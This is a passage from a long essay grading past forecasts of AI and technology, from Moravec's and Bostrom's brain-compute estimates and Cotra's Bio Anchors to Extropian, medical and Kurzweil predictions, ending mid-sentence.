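This grade depends on counting the arithmetic of graphics cards, which is generous. These chips perform the same simple operation on many numbers at once, while Moravec had general-purpose computers in mind. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, quotes a later passage in which he rated personal computers in 2008 as about equal to a 0.1-gram brain. That is a 15,000th of a human brain, or roughly 7 billion instructions per second. A $300 graphics card from the same year could do more than a trillion operations per second. Choosing one number over the other moves the date of parity with the human brain by 11 to 15 years. Modern AI programs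 run mostly on graphics chips and similar processors, so the higher number is probably better for AI.

Memory did not keep up with computing speed. Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte. This comes to $10^{14}$ bytes, or one byte for each instruction per second. Computers usually had the same ratio, and he thought it had stayed constant throughout the history of computing. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, about 1/3,000 of what he thought the brain needed.

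Moravec was also wrong about who would pay for computing power. AI companies did not wait for machines to become cheap, and they now buy far more computing power than his $20 million supercomputer would have provided. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that in one quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped AI chips with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about $10^{15}$ low-precision operations per second. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, those shipments had the raw power of about 20 million human brains.

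### What happened to the software

Moravec had evidence that software improves with hardware. He observed that a vision program could track a white line with a million instructions per second and follow a road with 100 million. Programs that read print and recognised speech had also improved as computers got faster. This is good evidence that slow computers had limited these programs, but it doesn't show that faster ones would be enough for the rest of intelligence. Moravec acknowledged that his data on vision went no further than about 10 billion instructions per second.

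His timetable for robots allows a more direct test because it has intermediate dates. Moravec predicted four generations, each taking about a decade:

| Period | Instructions per second | Expected ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | $10^9$ | General-purpose robots that move around and handle everyday objects |
| 2010–2020 | $3 \times 10^{10}$ | Robots that learn from their own successes and failures |
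| 2020–2030 | $10^{12}$ | Robots that simulate an action before trying it |
| 2030–2040 | $3 \times 10^{12}$ | Robots that reason and understand language |

(The last figure is lower than the $10^{13}$ he gave for the brain in the same essay.)

The computing power for Moravec's first generation of robots arrived on time, but in 2010 nobody could buy a general-purpose robot that worked in factories and offices and might later clean houses. Language, which he placed last, came early, with chatbots answering questions and writing programs in the early 2020s, before robots could do ordinary housework. He knew better than most people that seeing and moving are harder for machines than chess, but he still expected researchers to master vision and movement first and build reasoning on top.

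### Vinge's window and Bostrom's range

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the same hardware trend in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) to predict greater than human intelligence within thirty years. Such an intelligence could design better ones, and progress would then become too fast for people to foresee. Vinge called this point the Singularity. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, so he gave dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

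Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another thought single neurons might do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the brain could be ten billion times more powerful than computers of the time.

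Vinge expected the software to be difficult, with "lots of false starts", and thought that thinking machines would probably need hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. These expectations fit poorly with 2005, the start of his window. If hardware matched the brain between 2003 and 2033 and the software took years longer, 2005 was possible only if nearly everything went well. He gave no probability, so the forecast will be hard to score even after the window closes in 2030.

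He also described signs that the Singularity would not happen. Engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Clock speeds did level off then, but heat was the cause, and total computing power kept growing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more careful version of the argument in a 1998 paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* He presented the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the century, or by about 2033. Instead of relying on a single estimate of the brain, he used a range. The bottom was Moravec's $10^{14}$. For the top he counted signals between neurons, taking $10^{11}$ neurons with 5,000 connections each and about 100 signals per second on each connection:

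$$10^{11} \times 5{,}000 \times 100 = 5 \times 10^{16}$$

Each signal carries several bits, so he rounded this up to $10^{17}$ operations per second. If Moore's law held, he expected the fastest computers to reach the bottom of the range between 2004 and 2008 and the top between 2015 and 2024. They passed $10^{14}$ in 2005 and $10^{17}$ in 2018, so both hardware forecasts were right.

For the software, Bostrom suggested copying how the brain learns. Neuroscientists would work out the brain's basic structure and learning rules, and engineers would build artificial neural networks that learned from experience in a similar way. Neural networks did become the main method in AI, but neuroscience contributed much less than he expected. He later explained that he had only meant to present the case for an early date, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

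### From running a brain to training one

By 2018, the fastest computers were above the whole of Bostrom's range, but nobody had built a machine with general human abilities. One explanation is that these estimates counted the computation needed to run a finished mind when they should have counted the computation needed to produce one.

Modern AI systems need far more computing power to train than to run. Developers train a neural network by showing it enormous numbers of examples and adjusting it slightly each time. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train. A computer that matched Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain would need about thirty years to do this. Moravec foresaw part of the problem. He expected "big computers at the factory" to do the learning and copy the results into cheaper robots, but his date for parity didn't account for the computation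 that learning would take.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that instead estimated the computation needed to train an AI system. The biological anchors report, or Bio Anchors, forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Later writers usually treat her date as one for AGI.

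Nobody knew how much computing it would take to train such a system, so she used six biological comparisons, or anchors:

- One anchor was the computing a human brain does while growing up. At $10^{15}$ operations per second for $10^9$ seconds (about 32 years), this is $10^{24}$.
- Another was the computing done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She put this at $10^{25}$ operations per second for $10^{16}$ seconds, or $10^{41}$. Most of it took place in tiny worms called nematodes.
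- A third assumed a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
- The other three assumed a neural network of roughly the brain's size, and differed in how long the network had to act before finding out whether it had done well.

This last difference multiplies the computing needed for every lesson. If a system has to act for a year before it learns whether a plan worked, each lesson takes about 30 million times as much computing as one that lasts a second.

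Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility to get a probability distribution for the computing required. She then projected how much computing developers would be able to use each year, given cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms, which let developers reach the same result with less computing. Researchers call this combined total "effective compute". The median date in her report was about 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

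### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, attacked the whole approach in an imaginary dialogue that runs from Moravec in 1988 to Open Philanthropy in 2020. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, he argued, and ignorance of either of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast.

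He argued that the brain shows how much computing power evolution happened to need, and that engineers will use computing power so differently that they can infer almost nothing from this about how much they will need. He compared computing power to electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when a computer can draw 20 watts.

Yudkowsky imagined Moravec replying that the brain is still some evidence of how much computing power AI needs, because evolution works blindly and competent engineers should not need vastly more computing power than it did. Yudkowsky answered that, if so, computers should already match the vision and agility of a spider. This is a fair test of Moravec's assumption, because his intermediate forecasts for robots failed in the same way.

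Cotra could reply that her model already included better algorithms, which she assumed would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption by applying it to the 15 years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, the computing needed would have fallen by a factor of between 32 and 180, and he used about 50. Researchers using only the methods of 2006 should therefore have been able to match the AI of 2021 with about 50 times the computing power it used. He found this absurd, because researchers in 2006 were only just learning to train networks with many layers.

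His objection is compatible with AGI arriving soon. He thought developers would look for cheaper methods than the ones Cotra costed, so if current methods would produce AGI by 2050, somebody would probably find a faster way first. He also suspected that her model had enough adjustable inputs to produce whatever date seemed reasonable. Its median forecast was thirty years away, like the forecasts Vinge had joked about in 1993.

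### Which inputs were wrong

In February 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed the report's record in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thought Cotra had been right on the most disputed point, that AI would improve mainly through more effective compute, but her date of around 2050 no longer looked plausible to him. Her model had given less than a 10% chance of AGI by the date in the middle of the range of current forecasts.

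Alexander relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked Tom Davidson's 2023 model by comparing its inputs with measurements from Epoch AI. Davidson's model extended Cotra's approach to include AI speeding up AI research. The table gives growth per year. The first expected figure follows from the other two.

| Input | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 2.8× | 3.6× |
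| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the error came from algorithms. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, so they roughly foresaw the boom in data centers. They ignored the growing length of training runs, which explains some of the smaller error in the first row.

In a simple calculation, the error adds about ten years to the forecast. Alexander describes the gap between GPT-3 and AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. If growth is steady at a factor of $g$ per year, crossing that gap takes $12/\log_{10} g$ years. That is about 22 years from 2020 with the uncorrected $g = 3.6$, and about 12 with $g = 10.7$, which corrects both algorithms and computing power. Correcting only the algorithms gives 13 years, while correcting only the computing power gives 18. Cotra's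 own model allowed growth rates to change over time, so its dates differ from these.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an older program, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. It halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7× per year. Cotra lowered this rate because she thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower than progress on the image test, which researchers had been working on directly. The adjustment made her estimate worse, but most of the error came from the study itself. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

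She had warned readers that of the four main parts of her model, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the warning and criticized her for putting her effort into the wrong parts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. A range of growth rates would have given early dates a higher probability.

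Alexander sees the record as encouraging for forecasters. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 for AGI, close to many forecasts made in 2025 and 2026. This agreement doesn't show that the date is right, because nobody can yet check how much computing AGI requires, the input Yudkowsky objected to most. The higher growth rate also strengthens his backward test. If algorithms had improved threefold every year since 2006, the 50-fold gain he ridiculed would have been about 14-million-fold.

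Alexander's best reply to Yudkowsky is that no new paradigm had overturned the trend by early 2026. AI systems began improving faster on long tasks in about 2024, when developers started letting them do much more computing while answering a question. Alexander considers this change too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted. Others could reasonably disagree, since Yudkowsky never specified how large the shift had to be.

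Soon afterwards, in *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on an objection to the brain comparison itself from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had assumed that AI in 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons between other artificial and natural systems, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later.

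The model starts from the requirement in 2020 and lowers it every year as algorithms improve. If the starting figure could equally well describe 2015, the requirement in 2020 should already have been lower, by about fourfold at Cotra's rate of progress or about 240-fold at the measured rate. Correcting the growth rate therefore makes the uncertainty about the starting point much more serious.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from a group that forecasts AI progress, still judges that brain-based forecasts have a "surprisingly good track record". Around 2000, it notes, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s, and the group thinks their contemporaries would probably have done worse. The hardware forecasts deserve that praise, but the AGI forecasts can't be confirmed until AGI arrives, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* itself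 lists 2010 as Moravec's first date. The group no longer uses the brain to estimate how much effective compute AGI needs. It instead extrapolates METR's time horizons, which measure what AI systems can already do.

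## The Extropians of the 1990s

The Extropians, a small group centered on California, were some of the most enthusiastic readers of Moravec and Vinge. They expected computers to overtake the brain. They also expected machines that build things atom by atom, an end to aging, the revival of frozen bodies, private digital money and settlements in space. Like Kahn and Wiener, they made forecasts about much besides computing, and most of the dates they gave have now passed.

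### Who they were and what they believed

Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, according to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). They coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, studied at Oxford and moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. He chose his new surname to remind himself to keep improving. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, lists 17 issues up to 1996, with articles on neural networks, privately produced law, wormholes and ocean colonies.

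The group was tiny, with about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on the mailing list, according to McClellan (1995) in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper the *Observer*. The magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to *The Extropian Creed* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Many people on the list later became influential, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, and Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, who both worked on digital money.

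More summed up their outlook in five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order meant that free markets organize society better than governments do, and More told McClellan that private owners would look after the oceans and the air. He later replaced this principle with "open society". Many members had signed up for cryonics, the freezing of a person's body or brain after death in the hope that future doctors can repair it. They also hoped for uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer that models its neurons.

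Max More insisted that none of this needed new physics. He said Extropians followed chains of reasoning further than most people were prepared to. But a long chain of reasoning can easily be wrong even when each step is likely to be right. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

Marvin Minsky discussed this problem in his foreword to Drexler's *Engines Of Creation*, a 1986 book that most Extropians knew well. He compared long-range forecasting to building a tall, slender tower, and recommended supporting each step in several different ways. If each step rests on two independent arguments, and each argument has an 80% chance of being sound, both fail only 4% of the time, and the chance that all five steps hold rises to $0.96^5$, or 82%. Minsky also warned that wishes and fears bias people's judgment without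 their noticing. Extropians who had paid to be frozen obviously wanted the later steps to work.

Their optimism is easier to understand given how quickly computers and the web were spreading. The share of American households with a computer rose from 23% in 1993 to 51% in 2000. The number of websites grew from about 130 in June 1993 to about 100,000 in January 1996, doubling roughly every three months. The group depended on this growth, since most members met through the mailing list. Bostrom suspects that the "irrational exuberance" of the dot-com years also helped the movement.

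### The FAQ's date for the Singularity

*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* preserves answers by several members, with additions as late as January 2011. Its most common guess for the Singularity is about 2035. It calls the trend in computers the strongest argument for the timing and supports this with a calculation comparing the brain with "today's computers (in 1998)". A nearby remark that clock speeds leveled off at about 5 gigahertz must be a later addition.

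The calculation starts with $10^{11}$ neurons, each with 1,000 synapses that can fire 1,000 times a second:

$$10^{11} \times 1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 10^{17} \text{ bits per second}$$

A 300-megahertz PC that handles 64 bits per cycle manages $1.9 \times 10^{10}$ bits per second. For the cost of hiring one engineer, a company could buy about a hundred PCs, or roughly $2 \times 10^{12}$ bits per second. The brain is therefore ahead by a factor of about 50,000. Performance for a given price had doubled about every two years since the first electronic computers, so closing the gap takes

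$$2 \times \log_2(50{,}000) \approx 31 \text{ years}$$

The FAQ rounds this up to 16 doublings, or 32 years. That gives 2030, five years before the common guess it was supposed to support. The total brainpower of people and computers together would then start to rise sharply.

The table shows how the unrounded date changes with each assumption.

| Assumption changed | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2029 |
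| The brain is ten times less powerful | 2023 |
| The brain is ten times more powerful | 2036 |
| Price-performance doubles every 18 months | 2022 |
| Price-performance doubles every three years | 2045 |
| One PC has to match the brain, instead of a hundred | 2043 |
| Software takes ten years longer than hardware | 2039 |

As in Moravec's version, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by less than seven years, while any delay in the software pushes it back by the full length of the delay. The FAQ gives no estimate for software.

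The hardware already exists if graphics cards count. The RTX 5090 from the previous section performs about $10^{14}$ operations per second on 32-bit numbers, or $3 \times 10^{15}$ bits per second. About thirty of them match the FAQ's estimate of the brain's computing speed. Together they cost around $60,000, well under a year's pay for most American engineers, but whether they can do an engineer's work depends on the software.

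The FAQ also defines the Singularity in two ways. One is Vinge's point beyond which nobody can foresee events. The other is the moment when progress is fastest, before physical limits slow it down. This second Singularity is the inflection point of an S-curve, and such points are hard to date in advance.

Some Extropians expected growth to be faster than exponential. In 1996 a subscriber to the list argued in a letter, *Nanotechnology*, that computers would keep doubling in power every eighteen months, but that these would become subjective months once computers did the research. The first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 because the researchers now thought twice as fast, then 4.5, and so on. In years, the total is

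$$1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + \dots = 3$$

so infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. This assumes that thinking is the only thing that slows research down. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for a chip factory to open and for experiments to finish.

The FAQ makes a similar argument from history. More people have more ideas, which support more people. If growth rises with the square of size, $y' = ky^2$, the solution is $y = 1/(k(T-t))$, which becomes infinite at time $T$. The FAQ concedes that the historical evidence for such a curve may come from selection bias, since people remember more recent events as important. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this kind of curve to world population and found that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but its growth began to slow within about ten years.

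### Molecular nanotechnology in 10 to 25 years

Most of the Extropians' other hopes depended on the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for molecular nanotechnology. He imagined assemblers, tiny machines that would build products and copies of themselves by putting each atom in place. According to the FAQ, assemblers could make possible computers millions of times denser and faster, desktop factories that could build almost anything, and robots small enough to enter cells and repair aging or frozen bodies.

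It gives several reasons to expect this:

- The physicist Richard Feynman had argued in 1959 that no physical law rules out atomically precise machines.
- IBM researchers had spelled out their company's name in individual xenon atoms.
- Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) had examined heat, quantum effects and other possible causes of failure, and found no insurmountable obstacle.
- Living cells already run on molecular machines, and some bacteria copy themselves in fifteen minutes.

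The technology might arrive in "as little as ten years" if current trends continued without a world war or an economic disaster. The author's guess was 20 or 25 years. The answer is undated, but it includes a complaint that the American government lags behind Japan in funding nanotechnology, so it was probably written before the government launched a large national program in 2000. Even the longest estimate has therefore run out. Chemists can now design new proteins and simple molecular motors, but nobody has built an assembler.

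All four reasons support the claim that assemblers are possible, but not any estimate of how long they will take. There was no series of improving assemblers to extrapolate, although the phrase "if current trends continue" suggests one. Drexler did use a real trend in 1993, when he told *Wired* that miniaturization pointed to devices of molecular size around 2015. Elon University's collection of 1990s forecasts also includes his claim that a million supercomputers of the day could then fit in a pocket. A good phone in 2015 could match a handful of those supercomputers. Most parts of its transistors were still at least ten times as wide as a small molecule, and manufacturers had shrunk them by improving the old method of etching silicon, which doesn't lead to machines that place single atoms.

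The best point in the FAQ's answer comes from Tim May, a former Intel physicist on the list, who thought the main barrier was finding profitable uses for the intermediate technologies, because each step would have to pay for the next. Chips had improved this way, with the profits from each generation funding a better one, but a half-finished assembler would have no customers.

By 2005, Bostrom reports, worldwide funding for nanotechnology research had reached billions of dollars, but little of the work resembled Drexler's plan. Most of the money went to new materials and coatings, which were profitable but brought assemblers no closer. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that assemblers outside biology were impossible. Bostrom replied that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning. Even if assemblers are possible, the FAQ's date was still wrong.

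### Seven forecasts from 1995

In a 1995 *Extropy* feature called "Future Forecasts", seven contributors gave dates for developments such as indefinite human lifespans and machines that would eat asteroids and reproduce. The contributors were the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the cryonics executive Stephen Bridge, Drexler, the futurist FM-2030, the programmer Mark Miller, More and Szabo. These are almost certainly the forecasts that the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok graded in *Grading Extropian Predictions* (2023).

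According to a reader's second-hand summary of Tabarrok's results, Drexler did worst of the seven. The table includes the four forecasts that the summary attributes to him, along with other dated forecasts from him and from the FAQ. The grades are as of October 2026.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide hypertext system | Drexler, 1986 | 1996 | True |
| Devices of molecular size | Drexler, 1993 | About 2015 | False |
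| Molecular nanotechnology | FAQ, 1990s | 10 to 25 years later | False |
| Complete molecular assemblers | Drexler, 1995 | 2026 | False |
| Revival of cryonics patients | Drexler, 1995 | 2026 | False |
| Uploaded minds | Drexler, 1995 | 2026 | False |
| Much of the economy outside the solar system | Drexler, 1995 | 2026 | False |
| Jump in total human and computer brainpower | FAQ, 1998 | About 2030 | Open |

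The forecast about the economy is so extreme that the summary may misstate it. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, has traveled for 49 years and is about one light-day from Earth. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 1,500 times farther away.

Three of Drexler's four failed forecasts for 2026 depended heavily on the fourth, the arrival of assemblers. According to the FAQ, nanotechnology would provide the tools both for mapping a brain in enough detail to upload it and for repairing frozen tissue. This dependence should have made Drexler more careful about the dates, but he gave assemblers and everything built with them the same deadline, which left no time for the later steps. If assemblers had a 60% chance of arriving by 2026, and revival then had a 50% chance of following by the same year, revival by 2026 would have only a 30% chance.

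The failure to revive anyone by 2026 counts against the predicted date more than against cryonics itself, because frozen patients could still be revived later. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle joked that a proper clinical trial would freeze some patients and check on them after 150 years. He argued for signing up on the grounds that frozen people might live again, while everyone else certainly stays dead, but this leaves out the price. If freezing costs $80,000 and has a 1% chance of working, it is worth buying only for someone who values the extra life at more than $8 million.

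People other than the Extropians made such forecasts too. In *STINE*, a message to the list, the science fiction writer Damien Broderick quoted a 1996 report by a team at British Telecommunications that expected the average western lifespan to reach 100 by 2020. The actual figure that year was about 80. The team also expected self-programming computers as early as 2005, and thought AI that emulated the human brain might exist by 2016. Broderick called these projections modest. Because a telephone company's forecasters made errors like these, the Extropians' libertarian politics and odd habits can't be the main reason for theirs.

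### Hypertext, the internet and digital cash

The Extropians' forecasts about computer networks were much more accurate. In *Engines of Creation*, which also introduced assemblers, Drexler expected a worldwide system of hypertext, or text with links to other documents, within about a decade. The World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991 and had tens of millions of users by 1996, so he was right about both the technology and the date. He also hoped that links would work in both directions, so that readers of a claim could find its critics, but web links only point one way.

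Drexler's book forecast both worldwide hypertext and assemblers, but the two forecasts started from very different positions. In 1986, people had been using small hypertext systems for almost twenty years, and extending them to the whole world mainly required cheaper computers and more connections, which were already on the way. Nobody had built even a crude assembler, so cheaper components would not be enough to fulfil that forecast.

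Others besides Drexler expected a large network. In 2003 Hanson asked the Extropians' list who had foreseen the internet's 1990s growth. Newstrom (2003) replied with examples in *Who Anticipated Internet Exploding in 90s?*. J. C. R. Licklider of MIT described a "Galactic Network" of connected computers in 1962. Al Gore, then a senator, called for a national telecommunications highway in 1986 and proposed a network running at 3 gigabits per second in 1988. In 1989 he told a House committee that computers would become common in homes and small businesses, and that access to supercomputers would be very widespread.

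Hanson objected that a history of what people did doesn't show what they predicted. Harvey Newstrom answered that every plan for a network contains a prediction of how people will use it. His examples show that officials expected a national network and were trying to fund one, but their plans were mostly to give researchers access to supercomputers. The officials foresaw the connections much better than the shopping, gossip and entertainment that most people would use them for.

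Forecasts of the internet's effects are harder to grade. In 1995 the writer Kirkpatrick Sale warned that new technology was overwhelming communities and institutions, and Elon University's collection includes another forecast that people would come to hate the internet and themselves. Many people would now agree with both, but neither included a date or a standard for judging whether it had come true.

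Digital cash was the Extropians' most distinctive success. Neural's *Extropy n.2* lists an article by Finney, in a 1993 issue, on protecting privacy with electronic cash, and the magazine published several articles on the subject in 1995. According to The Monetary Future's *Introduction to Digital Cash* (2009), Mark Grant foresaw in one of these that anonymous digital cash would cause conflict with the police and national governments. Outside the group, the journalist Steven Levy wrote in *Wired* in 1994 that cryptography could combine the ease of electronic payment with the anonymity of cash, as Elon University records.

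Levy was writing about the cryptographer David Chaum's company DigiCash, which went bankrupt in 1998. Bitcoin started in 2009, and Finney received the first payment. Bitcoin fulfilled the hope for electronic money that no government or bank issues, and governments clashed with its users over crime and taxes, as Grant had expected. But it is not anonymous in the way Levy described, because anyone can see all the transactions, and investigators can often connect them to people. Most everyday electronic payments go through banks and card companies, which know who paid whom.

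This forecast partly came true because the forecasters worked on it, just as chip companies had helped fulfill Moore's law by planning for it. Finney and Szabo had both designed forms of digital money before Bitcoin. Nobody has established who created Bitcoin, though both are among the people most often suggested. Their work could help because a few programmers with ordinary computers could build and test a currency. The Extropians also worked for space settlement, but they could not build the rockets it required through a mailing list. Bitcoin Magazine's *how extropian quest for digital cash secured our trips to the stars* quotes Szabo's view that space settlement would grow out of making Earth free and prosperous.

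### Medicine in 2008, as forecast in 1988

Cryonics supporters had reason to forecast medicine carefully because their lives might depend on it. In the February and March 1988 issues of the magazine *Cryonics*, Mike Darwin and Steve Harris tried to describe what medicine would be like in twenty years. Their forecast is a useful check on the others because it concerned the near future, did not depend on assemblers, and drew on Darwin's years in clinical medicine.

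Darwin knew the danger of forecasting. He compared forecasters like himself to Sadi Carnot, the founder of thermodynamics, who could describe a perfect heat engine but would have struggled to predict how well real engines would run twenty years later. He had also chuckled at old predictions, including Kahn and Wiener's. The table compares some of the pair's own forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
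|---|---|---|
| More surgery through small openings, with fiber optics | 2008 | True |
| Ultrasound machines shrink as fast as computers | 2008 | True, with hand-carried models by 1999 |
| Wider use of cholesterol drugs | Late 1990s | True |
| Antibodies that carry toxins to a few cancers | Early to mid-1990s | Late, with the first approved in 2000 |
| MRI scanners at the bedside | 2000 | Late, with the first cleared for sale in 2020 |
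| Computerized doctors in ambulances and intensive care | Late 1990s | False |
| A vaccine against tooth decay | Mid- to late 1990s | False |
| Frequent use of artificial blood | Early 2000s | False |
| Drugs that partly rejuvenate the brain | Early 21st century | False |

The ultrasound forecast shows when progress in computing can carry over to another field. Darwin and Harris reasoned that the computer inside an ultrasound machine accounted for almost all of its size and weight, so the machine would shrink as computers did. They noticed that MRI scanners have other physical limits, mainly the need for a strong magnet, but still expected bedside models twenty years too soon.

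They expected chemists to design many new antibiotics from the structure of a microbe's enzymes. Darwin said 24 years later that this forecast was simply wrong and that antibiotic research was all but dead. He was a little too hard on himself, since they had also predicted antiviral drugs of this kind. Drug companies introduced several for HIV from 1995, and these saved millions of lives.

Darwin thought his forecasts had been worst in his own specialty, protecting the brain after the heart stops. In 1999 his group announced that dogs had recovered fully from more than 16 minutes without a heartbeat. Thirteen years later, by his account, doctors still had no drug for this kind of brain damage. He admitted that while writing the forecast he had kept telling himself that almost none of it would happen in twenty years, but he had to come up with something.

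He blamed regulation, lawsuits and the cost of developing a drug, which he put at over a billion dollars. He said many of the predicted treatments had worked in the laboratory by 2000. Regulation was probably part of the reason, but some of the delay comes from the body itself. Darwin described a trial that follows 5,000 people for a year before five million people take the drug for twenty. Suppose the drug causes one death for every 50,000 years of use. The trial covers 5,000 years of use, so it has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. The later patients take the drug for a total of 100 million years, and it kills 2,000 of them. Only long experience with patients can reveal such effects, so faster computers do little to shorten the wait. An anti-aging drug would be especially hard to test, since people might take it for most of their lives.

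### How the Extropians judged forecasting

The Extropians were aware of many of these problems. Gregory Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, warned the list about naive extrapolation and pointed out that even the doubling time in Moore's law had changed. In 1997 Finney complained that the Singularity "stays about 20-30 years in the future". Lorrey (1997), in *Re: The Spike*, quotes Yudkowsky replying from memory that Moravec had already calculated 2035 in the early 1980s. If so, that date had stayed fixed and was getting closer, but Moravec's published dates had moved around more than this suggests.

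Others on the list doubted that forecasting past a Singularity made sense. One member argued that a forecast about 2098 would be no more accurate if made in 1998 than in 1898. Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, replied that a forecaster can be more accurate without ruling anything out, by putting more probability on what actually happens. Hanson had already proposed in *Extropy* that people bet on disputed questions in "idea futures", which would turn their opinions into prices. Prediction markets now do this for elections, wars and the release dates of AI systems.

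The list's members were slower to check their own predictions. In 2001 Randy Smith asked for volunteers to search the list's archive for failed predictions, because he had tried it himself and found the search function too slow. GBurch1 (2001) replied and mentioned some predictions he had made three years earlier. Smith's request was a good one, because a full search would have found the modest forecasts as well as the famous ones.

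More has returned to the subject in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. In December 2024 he published *Talking to My 1980 Self About the Future*, about how the future that had once excited him turned out. The following summer he began a series on the Singularity with *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* and *The Non-Singular Singularity*. Both titles suggest a slower, less sudden change than the one in the old FAQ.

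One of the Extropy Institute's two founders has defended the group's record more directly, in a comment that Roots of Progress published. Replying to the charge that Extropians had disbanded without directly accomplishing much, the founder argued that people from the community created Bitcoin and "developed AI and neural nets", and that the list had discussed many ideas that now seem prophetic. The claim about Bitcoin is plausible, but the one about neural networks is too strong. *Extropy* did run a seven-part introduction to them when few magazines for general readers would have, but researchers had been training such networks since the 1950s.

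## Ray Kurzweil's dated predictions

Ray Kurzweil shared many of the Extropians' expectations, but he made hundreds of dated predictions in books that reached a far larger audience. He was already a successful inventor. He built the first scanner that could read print in any typeface, used it in a reading machine for the blind, and later sold speech recognition software. Around 1980 he began collecting data on technological trends because he had noticed that most inventors fail through bad timing, even when their inventions work.

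Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The first two dates have passed, and several people have graded his predictions. Their scores range from 7% to 94%.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) explains the theory behind the dates. He treats the long exponential growth of computing as a series of S-curves. When one method, such as shrinking transistors, nears its limit, he argues, researchers look harder for a replacement. Computing had already used five methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

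Kurzweil also claimed that growth itself speeds up, because people use each generation of tools to build the next. For 49 machines from across the twentieth century, he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

His model of this is simple. Let $W$ be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to $W$. Suppose also that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing power in use. If spending on computers is constant, then

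$$\frac{dW}{dt} = cW, \qquad W = e^{ct}$$

which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, at a rate $g$, then

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = ce^{gt}W, \qquad W = \exp\left[\frac{c}{g}\left(e^{gt}-1\right)\right]$$

Now the growth rate, $ce^{gt}$, itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth. The model assumes that twice as much computing always produces new knowledge twice as fast. If good ideas get harder to find, the growth rate could stay constant or fall.

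Kurzweil fitted a curve of this kind to his data, so anyone can check it. If $C$ is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year $Y$, the curve is

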